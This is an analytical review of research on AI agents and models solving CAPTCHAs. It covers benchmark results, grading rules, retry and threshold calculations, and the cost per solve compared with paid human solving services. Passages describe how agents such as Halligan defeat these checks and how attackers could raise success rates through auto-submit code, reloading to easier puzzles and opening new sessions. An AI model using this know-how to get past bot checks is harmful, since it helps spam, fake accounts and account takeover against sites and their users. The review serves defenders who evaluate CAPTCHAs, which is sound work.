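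Two people who had not seen the puzzle formats before attempted the same 4,000 puzzles on the same screen, and only their first submission counted. They scored 94.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.4% for GPT-5.4. Six smaller agents that anyone can download, built to operate graphical interfaces, scored between 18.6% and 35.2%.

With 4,000 puzzles, sampling error is about one and a half points in either direction, so the ranking of the three commercial models is reliable for this set-up. It is weaker evidence of how the companies compare, because Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, ten months before GPT-5.4 and a year before Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

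The test conditions were also simpler than those on a live site. All puzzles of a type had the same page layout, and the software moved the cursor away from the controls before each screenshot so that hovering could not change their appearance. The test limited the number of steps but not the time. A solve that took 15 slow steps therefore counted as much as one that took two quick ones, though on a live site the session might have expired before the slower one finished.

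### Agents that never submit

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often each agent submitted an answer. In 16 of the 20 puzzle types, the agent must press a button to submit. In the other four, the page submits the answer automatically, either after the click that solves the puzzle or when a timer ends. An agent that stops without submitting fails, even if everything on the page is in the right place.

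| Agent | Submitted | Solved | Solved, as a share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.3% | 69.2% | 80% |
| UI-Venus-2 | 57.1% | 35.2% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | 55.6% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5% | 11.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 49.4% | 49% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 83.2% | 34.0% | 41% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 55.6% | 18.6% | 33% |

Dividing the number of puzzles solved by the number submitted changes the models' ranking. UI-Venus-2, a small open model, solved far fewer puzzles than GPT-5.4 overall but got a larger share of its submitted answers right. The last column probably overstates the ability of agents that often fail to submit, because they may finish the easy puzzles and abandon the hard ones.

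Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with no special training in operating a screen, is the extreme case. Its solve rate averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit by themselves and was at most 0.5% on each of the other 16. Two larger versions of Qwen behaved the same way, submitting on 20% of puzzles and solving between 11% and 12%. The models hardly ever had an answer checked on the other 16 types, so their low solve rates there don't show that the puzzles are too hard for them.

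An attacker can fix many failures to submit with ordinary code that presses the button when the model stops. Gemini 3.5 Flash left 13.7% of its puzzles unsubmitted. If none of those were ready to submit, its score of 69.2% is a fair measure of its ability. If they were correct as often as its submitted answers, the added code would raise its score to about 80%. The true figure is probably between the two.

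For each attempt, the tester should record whether the agent reached the puzzle, acted on it and submitted an answer, and whether the server accepted it. Rejected answers are some evidence that the puzzle is strong. If agents act on the puzzle but never submit an answer, an attacker may be able to fix them in an afternoon.

### Actions that are missing

Some 0% scores come from the tool that connects the model to the page. Hold Button asks the visitor to keep a button pressed for a few seconds. Four of the six downloadable agents in CaptchaArena scored 0% on it, while Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model overall, scored 97.5%. Zhang and colleagues say UI-TARS scored 0% because its set of actions has no way to hold the button. In one attempt it clicked on and around the button until it ran out of steps.

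The same problem affects Browser Use, the library behind the Open CaptchaWorld scores. Its actions often refer to numbered page elements, such as the third button, rather than screen positions. That works for forms and menus, but a picture is a single element, so its number doesn't specify where inside it to click. Zhang and colleagues cite MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark with 1,000 puzzles of 18 types, on which every Browser Use agent scored zero on six types. An agent that solved every puzzle of the other 12 types would still average only 67% across all 18.

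An operator should not count these zeros as protection, because they apply only to attackers who use that tool. CaptchaArena's five actions already include dragging and holding.

UI-TARS also had trouble with sliders and start screens. On one slider it made a series of drags of 6 to 18 pixels and stopped before the piece reached its slot. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on copies of the 2,600 puzzles from Halligan's benchmark, where 12 of the puzzle types begin with a start screen. UI-TARS kept clicking the same spot on that screen and reached the puzzle in only 11 of 1,200 attempts. It scored 0.9% on the whole benchmark and 0% on those 12 types, but it reached too few of those puzzles to show whether it could solve them.

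### How the grader treats a click

The grading rule can also change the score. For puzzles with irregular shapes, Zhang and colleagues stored the target's exact outline and accepted only clicks inside it. They then regraded the same clicks by a looser rule that accepted any click inside the smallest rectangle around the target. *MCA-Bench* uses a rectangle of this kind.

The difference was largest on Pick Area, where the visitor has to click the largest of several regions with curved borders. UI-TARS scored 33.0% when a click had to land inside the region's exact outline and 77.5% when it only had to land inside the rectangle around it. Random clicks inside the rectangle would hit the region 61.6% of the time, so UI-TARS did worse than random clicking there under the outline rule. On Geometry Click, where the targets are small objects, the rectangle rule added 5 to 8 points for the agents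 that could do the task at all.

An operator who changes the size of a CAPTCHA widget also changes the puzzle's difficulty for both agents and people. For Place Dot, CaptchaArena accepts a click less than 12.5 pixels from the target, measured in the original image. If a page shows that image at half its size, the agent has to click within about six pixels of the target on the screen.

### HLL: clutter, harder puzzles and checks on the process

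Song, Su and colleagues built ten families of puzzles, including sliders, jigsaws, icon sequences and scrambled pictures. They tested each agent on a plain page first, then changed one condition at a time. One version surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or deceptive content. Five families had a harder variant, with tighter tolerances or more confusing alternatives. Eight families had a version that checked how the agent reached the answer as well as whether the answer was right.

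The table gives the average percentage solved. The baseline for the harder variants is the average of the plain-page scores on the same five families.

| Agent | Plain page | Cluttered page | Five families, standard | Same five, harder | Eight families, answer only | Same eight, process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
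| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |

Clutter lowered the scores of four of these five agents by 8 to 11 points. The harder variants lowered scores much more, which is unsurprising because a designer can always make a puzzle harder. The result would help an operator only alongside a human score, which the main results don't include.

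The process checks affected the strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the most. The page recorded clicks, drags and changes of state, and the grader rejected an answer if they did not fit a legitimate solution. For example, a slider in the right place did not count without a plausible continuous drag. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, behind both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, because it often found the right answer in a way the rules did not allow.

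Smaller differences in these results are less reliable. A process check can only reduce the number of successes, because the answer still has to be right. Yet GPT-5.4 solved 50.25% of the scrambled pictures with the checks on and 36.5% with them off. Qwen-Max went from 0% to 20% on one puzzle family. On the sliders, clutter seemed to raise GPT-5.4's success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

Either the puzzles changed between conditions or chance can move a single score by more than ten points. The sample seems small, since all 64 scores under the process checks lie within 2.5 points of a multiple of ten, as they would if each agent saw only about ten different puzzles per family. The fall from 88.0% to 23.8% is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 under the checks could be.

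Song, Su and colleagues also examined records of failed attempts on plain pages. The weaker agents misread distorted text or picked the wrong category. Mid-level agents often identified the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest failed mainly on puzzles that need several actions in order, where they had to keep track of their previous actions. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining failures happens after the model has interpreted the picture correctly.

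### Does a model's accuracy limit the agent built on it?

Wang and colleagues did not test agents, arguing that their scores for bare models "effectively bound the performance of agentic systems". If this were true, an operator could skip browser tests and treat the offline score as the worst case.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at least half of the puzzles in *COGNITION*, but only 25% when it worked in a browser on the collection that most of those puzzles came from. The browser score is based on 20 puzzles and the two sets are not identical, but a drop is what one would expect, because a simple agent has all of the model's difficulties with the picture and some new ones.

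Halligan is the main evidence against the claim. Teoh and colleagues designed it to treat every CAPTCHA as a search problem. It first reads the instruction to work out what a solution has to achieve. Then it converts the picture into a simplified description of frames, movable elements and clickable points. Finally, it searches the possible arrangements for the one that best meets the goal and writes a short program to carry it out on the page.

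Other software finds the objects and the possible moves, and GPT-4o answers questions about candidates, such as which of two looks closer to the goal, so it usually doesn't have to name a position. A model that cannot say how many pixels to drag a slider may still recognise the picture in which the piece fits. Wang and colleagues are right that tools cannot repair a wrong reading of the picture, but they can replace a question the model gets wrong with one it gets right.

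Halligan solved 60.7% of the puzzles in its benchmark without any training on CAPTCHAs. The benchmark contained 100 puzzles for each of 26 types. Teoh and colleagues chose the types from commercial services by availability and popularity, keeping those that seemed to require human-level reasoning. GPT-4o in a Browser Use agent had solved 5.7% of Open CaptchaWorld, but the puzzles were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The CAPTCHA-X study gives a cleaner comparison because it used a single set of puzzles, on which a pipeline raised o3's score from 12% to 78%.

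These results contradict the claim that a bare model's score is an upper bound. That score measures how well an attacker would do by asking the model once and following its answer. An operator who wants to know the worst case also has to test a structured agent.

Teoh and colleagues sorted Halligan's 1,023 failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judged or compared candidates wrongly | 488 | 47.7% |
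| The answer was nearly right but not accepted | 280 | 27.4% |
| Object detection or another image tool gave bad results | 218 | 21.3% |
| The agent misunderstood the instruction | 37 | 3.6% |

The project's page prints 7 for the last cause, but the total and the percentage both imply 37. Very few failures came from the instruction, so wording it obscurely would do little to stop such an agent. The largest group came from the model's vision. This supports a weaker form of Wang and colleagues' argument: the model's vision does limit the agent, but a test that asks for coordinates does not measure that limit.

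Halligan's near misses include sliders a few pixels off, counts wrong by one and text with one wrong character. If the grader had accepted all of them, Halligan would have solved 71.4%. A sensible site would not accept a wrong count, so the real effect of a wider tolerance would be smaller. A designer who widens the tolerance to spare people frustration still risks letting more bots through.

### Halligan among paid human solvers

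Teoh and colleagues also tested Halligan on puzzles they had not chosen. For 30 days, they ran it as a worker on 2Captcha, a human solving service that lets anyone sign up as a worker. It solved 70.6% of the puzzles it received. They report that the puzzles came from nine CAPTCHA services and included 26 types, 17 of which came from services not in their benchmark.

The field result is the best evidence in these studies that an agent can handle puzzles its designers did not prepare for. Halligan scored higher on live puzzles than on stored ones, but the service's customers determined the mix, so the higher score does not show that live puzzles are easier. The puzzles also reached Halligan through the service's own software, so the score does not show how the agent would do if it visited the websites itself and faced their risk analysis.

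Halligan still has difficulty with puzzles that change while the visitor is looking at them. Teoh and colleagues note that it builds its description of the puzzle once and then searches within it, so the description goes out of date if the picture moves by itself. They suggest a version that represents time and a model that can process video. Halligan also has difficulty with puzzles that need expert knowledge. Teoh and colleagues give the example of a CAPTCHA on the chess site Lichess, which an agent could solve with a chess engine but many human visitors could not solve.

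## Working out success under a retry limit

Most sites let a visitor who fails one puzzle try another, so a solver's first-attempt accuracy understates its chance of getting in. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of retries from their single-attempt scores, assuming that the site serves a new puzzle of the same type after each failure and stops after a fixed number of attempts.

### The formula

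Let p be the solver's Pass@1 on a puzzle type, and k the number of attempts the site allows. The solver fails any one attempt with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, it fails all k with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one solve is therefore:

Success@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A solver that stops when it passes will often use fewer than k attempts. It always makes the first attempt. It makes the second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − p, and the third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − p)². The expected number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k − 1), which simplifies to:

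Expected attempts = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

For p = 40% and k = 3, the sum is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96.

| Pass@1 | Success@3 | Expected attempts per session, at most three | Attempts per pass, failed sessions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 2.71 | 10 |
| 40% | 78% | 1.96 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 94% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Retries add the most percentage points for solvers whose first-attempt success rate is in the middle of the range. They also help people, which is why sites allow them. A visitor who solves 90% of puzzles on the first attempt almost never fails three in a row.

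The last column does not depend on the cap, because expected attempts divided by Success@k is always 1/p. For example, in 100 sessions of up to three attempts, a solver with a Pass@1 of 10% makes about 271 attempts and passes about 27 times, which is ten attempts per pass. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of a successful solve by multiplying the price of a call by the expected attempts under the cap. That would give 2.71 calls per pass for this solver instead of ten.

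Any uncertainty in p carries over into Success@k. GPT-5 solved Patch_Select three times out of ten, which gives a predicted Success@3 of 66%. But the 95% interval for p runs from 7% to 65%, so Success@3 could be anywhere from 19% to 96%.

### Attempts on a live site are not independent

Wang and colleagues defend the independence assumption on the grounds that the prompt never changes and the model has no memory of earlier puzzles, so only the choice of puzzle and the model's randomness vary. That is reasonable for an offline test, but the formula works poorly on a live service.

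Sivakorn and Gottlieb provide the clearest test. Their live sessions allowed up to 20 puzzles. Even at 43.5%, the lower of their free models' offline scores, the formula predicts that a solver would fail all 20 about once in 90,000 sessions. The program failed 37 of 500 sessions, which under the formula would require p to be about 12%.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failed sessions to reCAPTCHA's risk analysis rather than to misread images. reCAPTCHA can also require several correct answers in a row to complete a session.

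Calculating Success@k from the average p overstates it when p differs between sessions but stays fixed within each one, as when a service trusts some sessions more than others. Suppose a solver has an 80% chance per attempt in half its sessions and no chance in the other half, because the service has already decided to reject it. Its average p is 40%, for which the formula gives a Success@3 of 78%. Its real Success@3 is just under 50%, and no number of retries will raise it above 50%.

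Puzzle types can have the same effect. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models from 2025 on live reCAPTCHA puzzles in a browser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials overall. It solved 47.1% of grids that stay the same, 21.2% of grids that replace each clicked picture, and none of the single photographs cut into squares. Five attempts at the first kind would give a Success@5 of 96%, while repeated attempts at the last kind would apparently never succeed.

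The Roundtable figures are rough. Roundtable sells a competing way to verify that a visitor is human, and it ran only 75 trials across the three models. It told the agents to stop after five puzzles, but they often continued.

The chance of success can also change from one attempt to the next. In the 2010 survey *CAPTCHAs*, Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues advised sites to serve harder puzzles after a visitor fails several times, which lowers p. They also found sites where repeated requests made the puzzle easier. Digg, for example, would show the same hidden word in several different images, so an attacker could read each letter from whichever version was clearest.

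Over a longer period, p can rise because the solver learns. Salman and Bicakci altered images to defeat their own fast classifier, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. Retraining the classifier on a general model's answers brought its accuracy back up to 65%. A Success@k measured before the retraining would have been too low afterwards.

### Learning from failure within a session

A more capable attacker might work out why an attempt failed and change its approach. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 with nine hard puzzle types, six from their main set and three from outside it. In each round, the model had up to three attempts at different puzzles of one type. It kept its earlier reasoning and answers, and received only a pass or fail result after each attempt. They ran five rounds per type and cleared the memory between rounds.

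| Type | Pass@1 without memory | Success@3 predicted by the formula | Rounds passed with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click_Order | 10% | 27.1% | 1 of 5 |
| Dice_Count | 0% | 0% | 1 of 5 |
| Patch_Select | 30% | 65.7% | 2 of 5 |
| Pick_Area | 20% | 48.8% | 2 of 5 |
| Place_Dot | 15% | 38.6% | 1 of 5 |
| Rotation_Match | 0% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Hole_Counting | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Relation_Match | 0% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
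| Symbol_Count | 3% | 8.7% | 0 of 5 |

Success@3 averaged 24.4% (11 of 45 rounds passed), while the formula predicts 21.0% (about 9.4 rounds). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

With five rounds per type, each result moves in steps of 20 percentage points. Two passes in five give a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 85%. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, not an estimate of success rates in deployment. They conclude that memory helps in some borderline cases but doesn't change which types are hard.

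Two differences between the formula's predictions and GPT-5's results roughly cancel out in the average. On the four types where GPT-5 had solved nothing without memory, the formula predicts no passes, but GPT-5 passed five rounds. On the other five types, the formula predicts about 9.4 passes, and GPT-5 got six.

Solved examples had already helped GPT-5 on Rotation_Match, which suggested that it had misunderstood what answer the puzzle required. Its two passes with memory fit that explanation, since a failure message gives it a reason to try another interpretation. A puzzle with a score of 0% gives weak protection if the cause is a misunderstanding that feedback can correct.

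The experiment probably understates what an attacker could learn. Clearing the memory after every round made the rounds comparable, but an attacker would keep whatever worked and use it in the next session.

### What a retry cap limits

A cap of k attempts limits the solver's chance of passing in one session, but not the number of sessions it can open. With a cap of three, a solver with p = 10% has a 27% chance of passing in one session and a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of passing at least once in ten sessions.

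Opening a new session can be as simple as starting a new browser. Sivakorn and Gottlieb did this for each of their 500 sessions, with no Google account or browsing history. reCAPTCHA responded by showing them a puzzle every time, but it did not shut them out.

Reducing the cap from three attempts to one raises the number of sessions this solver needs per pass from 3.7 to 10, while the number of puzzles it needs stays at ten. The cap therefore matters most when the site limits how many sessions a visitor can open, or when each session uses up some of the attacker's resources. If a site allows ten sessions an hour from one address, the solver gets about 2.7 passes an hour with three attempts per session and one pass with a single attempt.

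A stricter cap does little against a strong solver. At p = 90%, the same change reduces passes from almost 10 an hour to 9. It would also lock out one in ten people who solve 90% of puzzles at the first attempt, compared with one in a thousand when they have three attempts. Some people fail the same kind of puzzle every time, for example because of poor eyesight, so the real share locked out after three attempts is probably higher.

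Baecher and colleagues warn that enforcing a rate limit by counting attempts per internet address produces many false alarms when a whole institution shares one address.

### Skipping to an easier puzzle

The formula assumes that the solver answers every puzzle it receives. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, pointed out that an attacker may prefer to answer only when it is confident, because sites usually limit attempts per address. They therefore measured coverage, the share of puzzles the solver chooses to answer, and precision, the share of those answers that are right. If skipped puzzles don't count toward the limit, p should be the precision.

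Many CAPTCHA widgets make it easy to skip a puzzle. reCAPTCHA has a reload button that fetches another one, and Salman and Bicakci trained their program to recognise the button. Roundtable notes that reCAPTCHA chooses the type of puzzle, so a visitor cannot ask for a static grid. But an attacker could keep reloading until one appears.

The results in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* show how much it could matter whether skipping a puzzle counts as an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 solved an average of 3.0% of puzzles across 27 types, but 60% of one type, a jigsaw. Suppose a site offered all 27 types at random and allowed three attempts. If each skip counted as an attempt, the model would pass about 9% of sessions. If skips didn't count, it could skip until it got a jigsaw each time and pass 94%. The jigsaw score probably comes from only five puzzles, so the 94% figure is uncertain.

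An operator who offers several types should therefore judge the CAPTCHA by the easiest one a visitor can reach. Adding a hard type doesn't help if visitors can skip it. The operator can count reloads against the retry limit or replace a skipped puzzle with another of the same type, but either change makes the CAPTCHA harder for people who skip puzzles because they can't make out the picture.

### When to call a CAPTCHA broken

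Researchers disagree by a factor of thousands about how often a program must succeed before a CAPTCHA counts as broken.

Wang and colleagues use a first-attempt success rate (Pass@1) of 40%. This seems natural if a site allows three attempts, because Success@3 is then about 78%. If a site allows ten attempts, a solver reaches about 78% with a Pass@1 of only 14%.

Older standards are much stricter. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) wrote that programs should pass a human interaction proof, another name for a CAPTCHA, no more than once in 10,000 attempts (0.01%), depending on the cost of the attack and the value of the service. They wanted people to pass about 90% of the time, and warned that even a 1% success rate for machines may be too high when failing and retrying cost attackers little.

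Baecher and colleagues attribute a 5% rule of thumb to the developers of reCAPTCHA. Bursztein and colleagues thought a threshold of 0.01% was too ambitious, because random guesses can succeed, and called a CAPTCHA broken at a precision of 1%. By that standard, they broke 13 of 15 text CAPTCHAs from popular websites. With a threshold of 40%, between five and nine of the 13 would count as broken.

Their objection to 0.01% applies even more strongly to picture grids. Random guessing on a three-by-three grid succeeds 0.2% of the time, twenty times the limit set by Chellapilla and colleagues, so no grid of this kind could meet it.

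Liu and colleagues take the strictest position in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. They call a 50% pass rate a critical failure and want machine success near zero, because a single pass may give an agent access to sensitive data. Their selection rule was looser. They kept a puzzle type if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of about 20 trial puzzles and people solved more than 90%. A model that solved a quarter of the puzzles would pass within three attempts 58% of the time. The best agent averaged 5.9% on the final collection, but would still have an 84% chance of at least one pass in 30 attempts.

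The stricter the standard, the more puzzles a tester needs to show that a CAPTCHA meets it. Bursztein and colleagues recommend a test set of at least 1,000, so that one easy puzzle cannot push a solver over the 1% line. To show at the usual 95% level that p is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 37,000 puzzles with no solves, while the largest puzzle type in *COGNITION* has 48.

### What one pass is worth

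The standards differ partly because they suit different attacks. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)*, say that a CAPTCHA works if breaking it costs too much to be profitable. An attacker who pays c per attempt, earns v per pass and passes with probability p makes money if p × v is greater than c, so the break-even accuracy is c/v. The amounts below are invented to show how much the break-even accuracy can vary.

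| Value of one pass | Break-even p if an attempt costs 0.5 cents | Break-even p if an attempt costs 0.001 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent, such as a spam comment | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 cents, such as a fake account | 5% | 0.01% |
| $5, such as access to a customer's account | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

At half a cent per attempt, a solver with a Pass@1 of 5% would lose money posting spam comments but make a large profit breaking into accounts. Software that runs on the attacker's own computer costs almost nothing per attempt, which helps explain why researchers in 2005 wanted bots held to such low success rates. A threshold of 40% makes more sense against a model whose provider charges for every call, and is much less safe against free models like the ones Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran on a laptop.

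The damage from a given p depends on how many attempts attackers can make. Suppose a site can clean up 100 fake accounts a day. It can tolerate a p of 10% if its limits hold attackers to 1,000 attempts a day, but only 0.1% if they can make 100,000.

Where a single pass does serious harm, keeping the chance of any pass below 1% requires p to be below about 0.33% over three attempts and below about 0.003% over 300. Even a CAPTCHA that no program can solve would not protect such a page by itself, because an attacker with a lot to gain can pay a person to solve it.

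## Working out time and cost per solve against paid human solvers

Whether an attack is profitable depends on what each attempt costs. For an off-the-shelf model, most of that cost is the provider's bill, which anyone can estimate from a price list. Attackers could instead pay a human solving service, so the useful comparison is with those services' prices and speed.

### From the cost of a call to the cost of a solve

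Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long, and they convert pictures into tokens too. Input and output have separate prices:

Call cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The input is the picture and the instruction. The output is the answer and, with most reasoning models, the reasoning before it, even if the provider hides that text.

An attacker who makes N calls at a cost of c each spends N × c and gets about N × p accepted answers, where p is Pass@1. Dividing one by the other gives:

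Cost per solve = c / p

If a call costs 1 cent and its success rate p is 10%, a solve costs 10 cents on average. The formula that Wang and colleagues use, with a cap of three attempts, gives only 2.71 cents because it calculates the cost per session, and most of these sessions fail.

The gap shrinks as accuracy rises, so the capped formula is nearly right for broken puzzle types but makes strong ones look cheaper to attack than they are. GPT-5 solved none of the Dice_Count puzzles, so no amount of spending would have bought a solve, but the capped formula puts the cost of a solve at three calls.

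Even c / p can be too low, because p counts correct answers that arrive too late. When Motoyama and colleagues compared human solving services, they divided each price by the share of answers that were both correct and on time. A service that charges $2 per thousand and delivers 70% of its answers correctly within the deadline costs $2.86 per thousand useful answers. The same correction applies to models. If a model gets 60% of puzzles right but half of its correct answers miss the deadline, its effective p is 30% and its cost per solve doubles.

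Failed attempts also use up other resources the attacker pays for, such as internet addresses. Motoyama and colleagues noted in 2010 that many forums blocked an address after five to seven failed attempts. If each attempt uses addresses and other resources worth *a*, the cost per solve becomes (*c* + *a*) / *p*, and accuracy matters more than the price of the call. Suppose *a* is half a cent. A model that costs almost nothing to call but solves 40% of puzzles then costs about 1.3 cents per solve. A human service that charges 0.2 cents per accepted answer and gets 88% right costs about 0.8 cents.

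### A worked example

Wang and colleagues list GPT-5's 2025 prices as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with 1,000 input tokens, for the picture and the instruction, and a 100-token answer would cost 0.125 cents for the input and 0.1 cents for the answer, or 0.225 cents in total.

That estimate leaves out hidden reasoning, as do Wang and colleagues' cost estimates. They counted only the input and output tokens that providers reported and treated hidden tokens as unobservable. Their timings suggest that the omission is large. On the six hard puzzle types, GPT-5 averaged 43.4 seconds when the prompt included solved examples, which they put at two to three times as long as without examples. That implies roughly 14 to 22 seconds without them, far longer than a model needs to write a pair of coordinates. If GPT-5 generates 150 tokens a second,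 20 seconds of reasoning is 3,000 tokens, which would add 3 cents to the call.

The next table applies the same token counts to two cheaper models from the same price list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the open model Qwen3-VL cost $0.22 and $0.88. The table's amounts are in cents.

| Model | Cost of one call | Cost per solve at Pass@1 of 90% | At 40% | At 10% |
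|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answer only | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 with 3,000 reasoning tokens | 3.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3,000 reasoning tokens | 0.81 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, answer only | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.31 |

Reasoning makes a GPT-5 call about 14 times as expensive, so it pays for itself only if it raises accuracy at least 14-fold. That is possible only on puzzles the model almost never solves without reasoning. The choice of model affects cost even more, since a Qwen3-VL call costs about a hundredth as much as a GPT-5 call with reasoning.

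The prices date from 2025 and the token counts are assumptions. A tester can instead measure the cost per solve by sending a few dozen puzzles to a current model and dividing the bill by the number of correct answers.

### What researchers measured

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved the broken types for less than 10 cents each, in about tens of seconds. For the six hard types, they estimate an expected cost 10 to 100 times higher. Accuracy alone cannot explain a hundredfold difference, because a Pass@1 of 10% raises the cost per solve at most tenfold compared with a type the model always gets right. The rest must come from longer answers, or from types on which GPT-5 solved nothing, where the cost per solve has no finite value.

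The agent Halligan costs more than a single model call because it queries a model repeatedly while searching for a solution. Salman and Bicakci give its cost as $2.40 per 100 solutions, or 2.4 cents each, and its median time as 21.8 seconds. On their project page, Teoh and colleagues report a median of 4.5 seconds to compose a solution and 6.3 seconds to carry it out. Those times start after the agent converts the picture into its simplified description, so the conversion probably accounts for much of the difference.

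*Oedipus* (Deng, Ou and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest breakdown of time and cost per solve. Its system has one model write a plan in a small formal language, checks the plan, translates it into plain instructions and passes those to a model that sees the puzzle. Deng and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 200 reasoning puzzles and compared it with quotes from two unnamed commercial solving services.

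| Puzzle type | Oedipus with GPT-4 | Oedipus with Gemini | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Arkose) | 21.6 cents, 383 s | 5.3 cents, 337 s | 5.0 cents, 28 s | 3.0 cents, 15 s |
| Gobang (GeeTest) | 12.8 cents, 125 s | 3.2 cents, 102 s | 2.0 cents, 20 s | 2.0 cents, 10 s |
| Objects in space (GeeTest) | 8.7 cents, 39 s | 1.8 cents, 37 s | 0.5 cents, 8 s | 0.3 cents, 3 s |
| Objects in space (Yidun) | 9.3 cents, 39 s | 2.1 cents, 38 s | 0.5 cents, 8 s | 0.5 cents, 3 s |

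Deng and colleagues describe the services as marginally cheaper and in the same order of magnitude. That is fair for the Gemini version, which averages 3.1 cents against 2.0 and 1.5 for the services, but the GPT-4 version averages 13.1 cents, six to nine times as much as the services. They also give Oedipus an average of over 100 seconds per task, but that average comes from the first two types, and it took under 40 seconds on the other two.

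The true cost may be higher than the table shows. Multiplying each cost per solve by the number of solves gives a total of about $180 for the GPT-4 and Gemini runs, but Deng and colleagues report spending $320.55 on the experiment. They may have spent the rest on preparation, such as writing and correcting the plans, which an attacker would not need to repeat for every puzzle.

They also propose treating a program that solves 50% of puzzles as equally effective as a person if it costs less than a quarter as much as human labour, because four attempts succeed at least once 93.75% of the time. This rule is stricter than necessary. A program that stops at its first success needs two attempts per solve on average, so it matches a human service once each attempt costs less than half the price of an accepted human answer. The GPT-4 version meets neither standard.

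### What people charge

Paid human solving services quote prices per thousand answers. Motoyama and colleagues sent text CAPTCHAs to eight of them between September 2009 and February 2010, one puzzle every five minutes to each service. Prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds. At seven of the services, 86–89% of answers were correct, and at the eighth about 80% were. The researchers treated the most common answer across services as correct, but it differed from their own reading about 8% of the time.

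Paying more did not reliably buy a better service. BypassCaptcha charged $6.50 and had the highest error rate. Antigate charged $1, though the researchers bid $2 to get priority. Its median time of 9.6 seconds was almost as short as that of ImageToText, which charged $20.

In *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) tested a service that charged half a cent per CAPTCHA, or $5 per thousand. Its answers took 22.4 seconds on average and were right about 84% of the time. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online tasks, were cheaper and a little more accurate, at 87%. These accuracy figures are optimistic, since the researchers inferred the right answers from how much three people's answers agreed. By comparison, eBay's users passed 98.5% of the site's CAPTCHAs, according to its records.

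More recent prices are similar. In *C-FRAME* (2024), Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found that the services they studied charged about $1 to $4 per thousand modern CAPTCHAs, including those that judge a visitor's behaviour and may show no puzzle. They concluded that the economics had largely stayed the same since 2010. The security company F5 gives a range of $1 to $5. An unsigned blog post, *Why CAPTCHAs Are Dead (And What Replaces Them in 2026)* (2026), lists mid-2026 prices of $1.50 to $3 for reCAPTCHA image grids, with median times of 8 to 15 seconds, and $3 to $7 for Arkose puzzles, with median times of 15 to 30 seconds. The post is a weak source, but its prices for image grids fall within Nguyen and colleagues' range.

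The price depends on the puzzle. The quotes Deng and colleagues report in *Oedipus* work out to $3 to $50 per thousand solves, well above what Nguyen and colleagues found in the same year. The reasoning puzzles may have been that expensive, or Deng and colleagues may have mistaken a price per thousand for a price per hundred. If they made that mistake, the quotes would be $0.30 to $5 per thousand, which fits the other sources much better.

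### Checking the claim of "human-like cost"

Wang and colleagues conclude that models solve recognition puzzles "at human-like cost and latency". For human solvers, they use a cost of 0.5 to 2 US cents per challenge, citing Motoyama and colleagues, Bursztein and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues.

The cited works contain both ends of that range. Bursztein and colleagues paid half a cent, and ImageToText, the most expensive of Motoyama and colleagues' eight services, charged 2 cents. But the cheapest of the eight charged 0.1 cents, and Nguyen and colleagues, the only recent source of the three, give 0.1 to 0.4 cents. Compared with theirs, the range in *COGNITION* is five times too high at both ends. A unit error could also have produced it, since prices and wages between $0.50 and $2 per thousand appear throughout the 2010 study, but the two prices explain it well enough.

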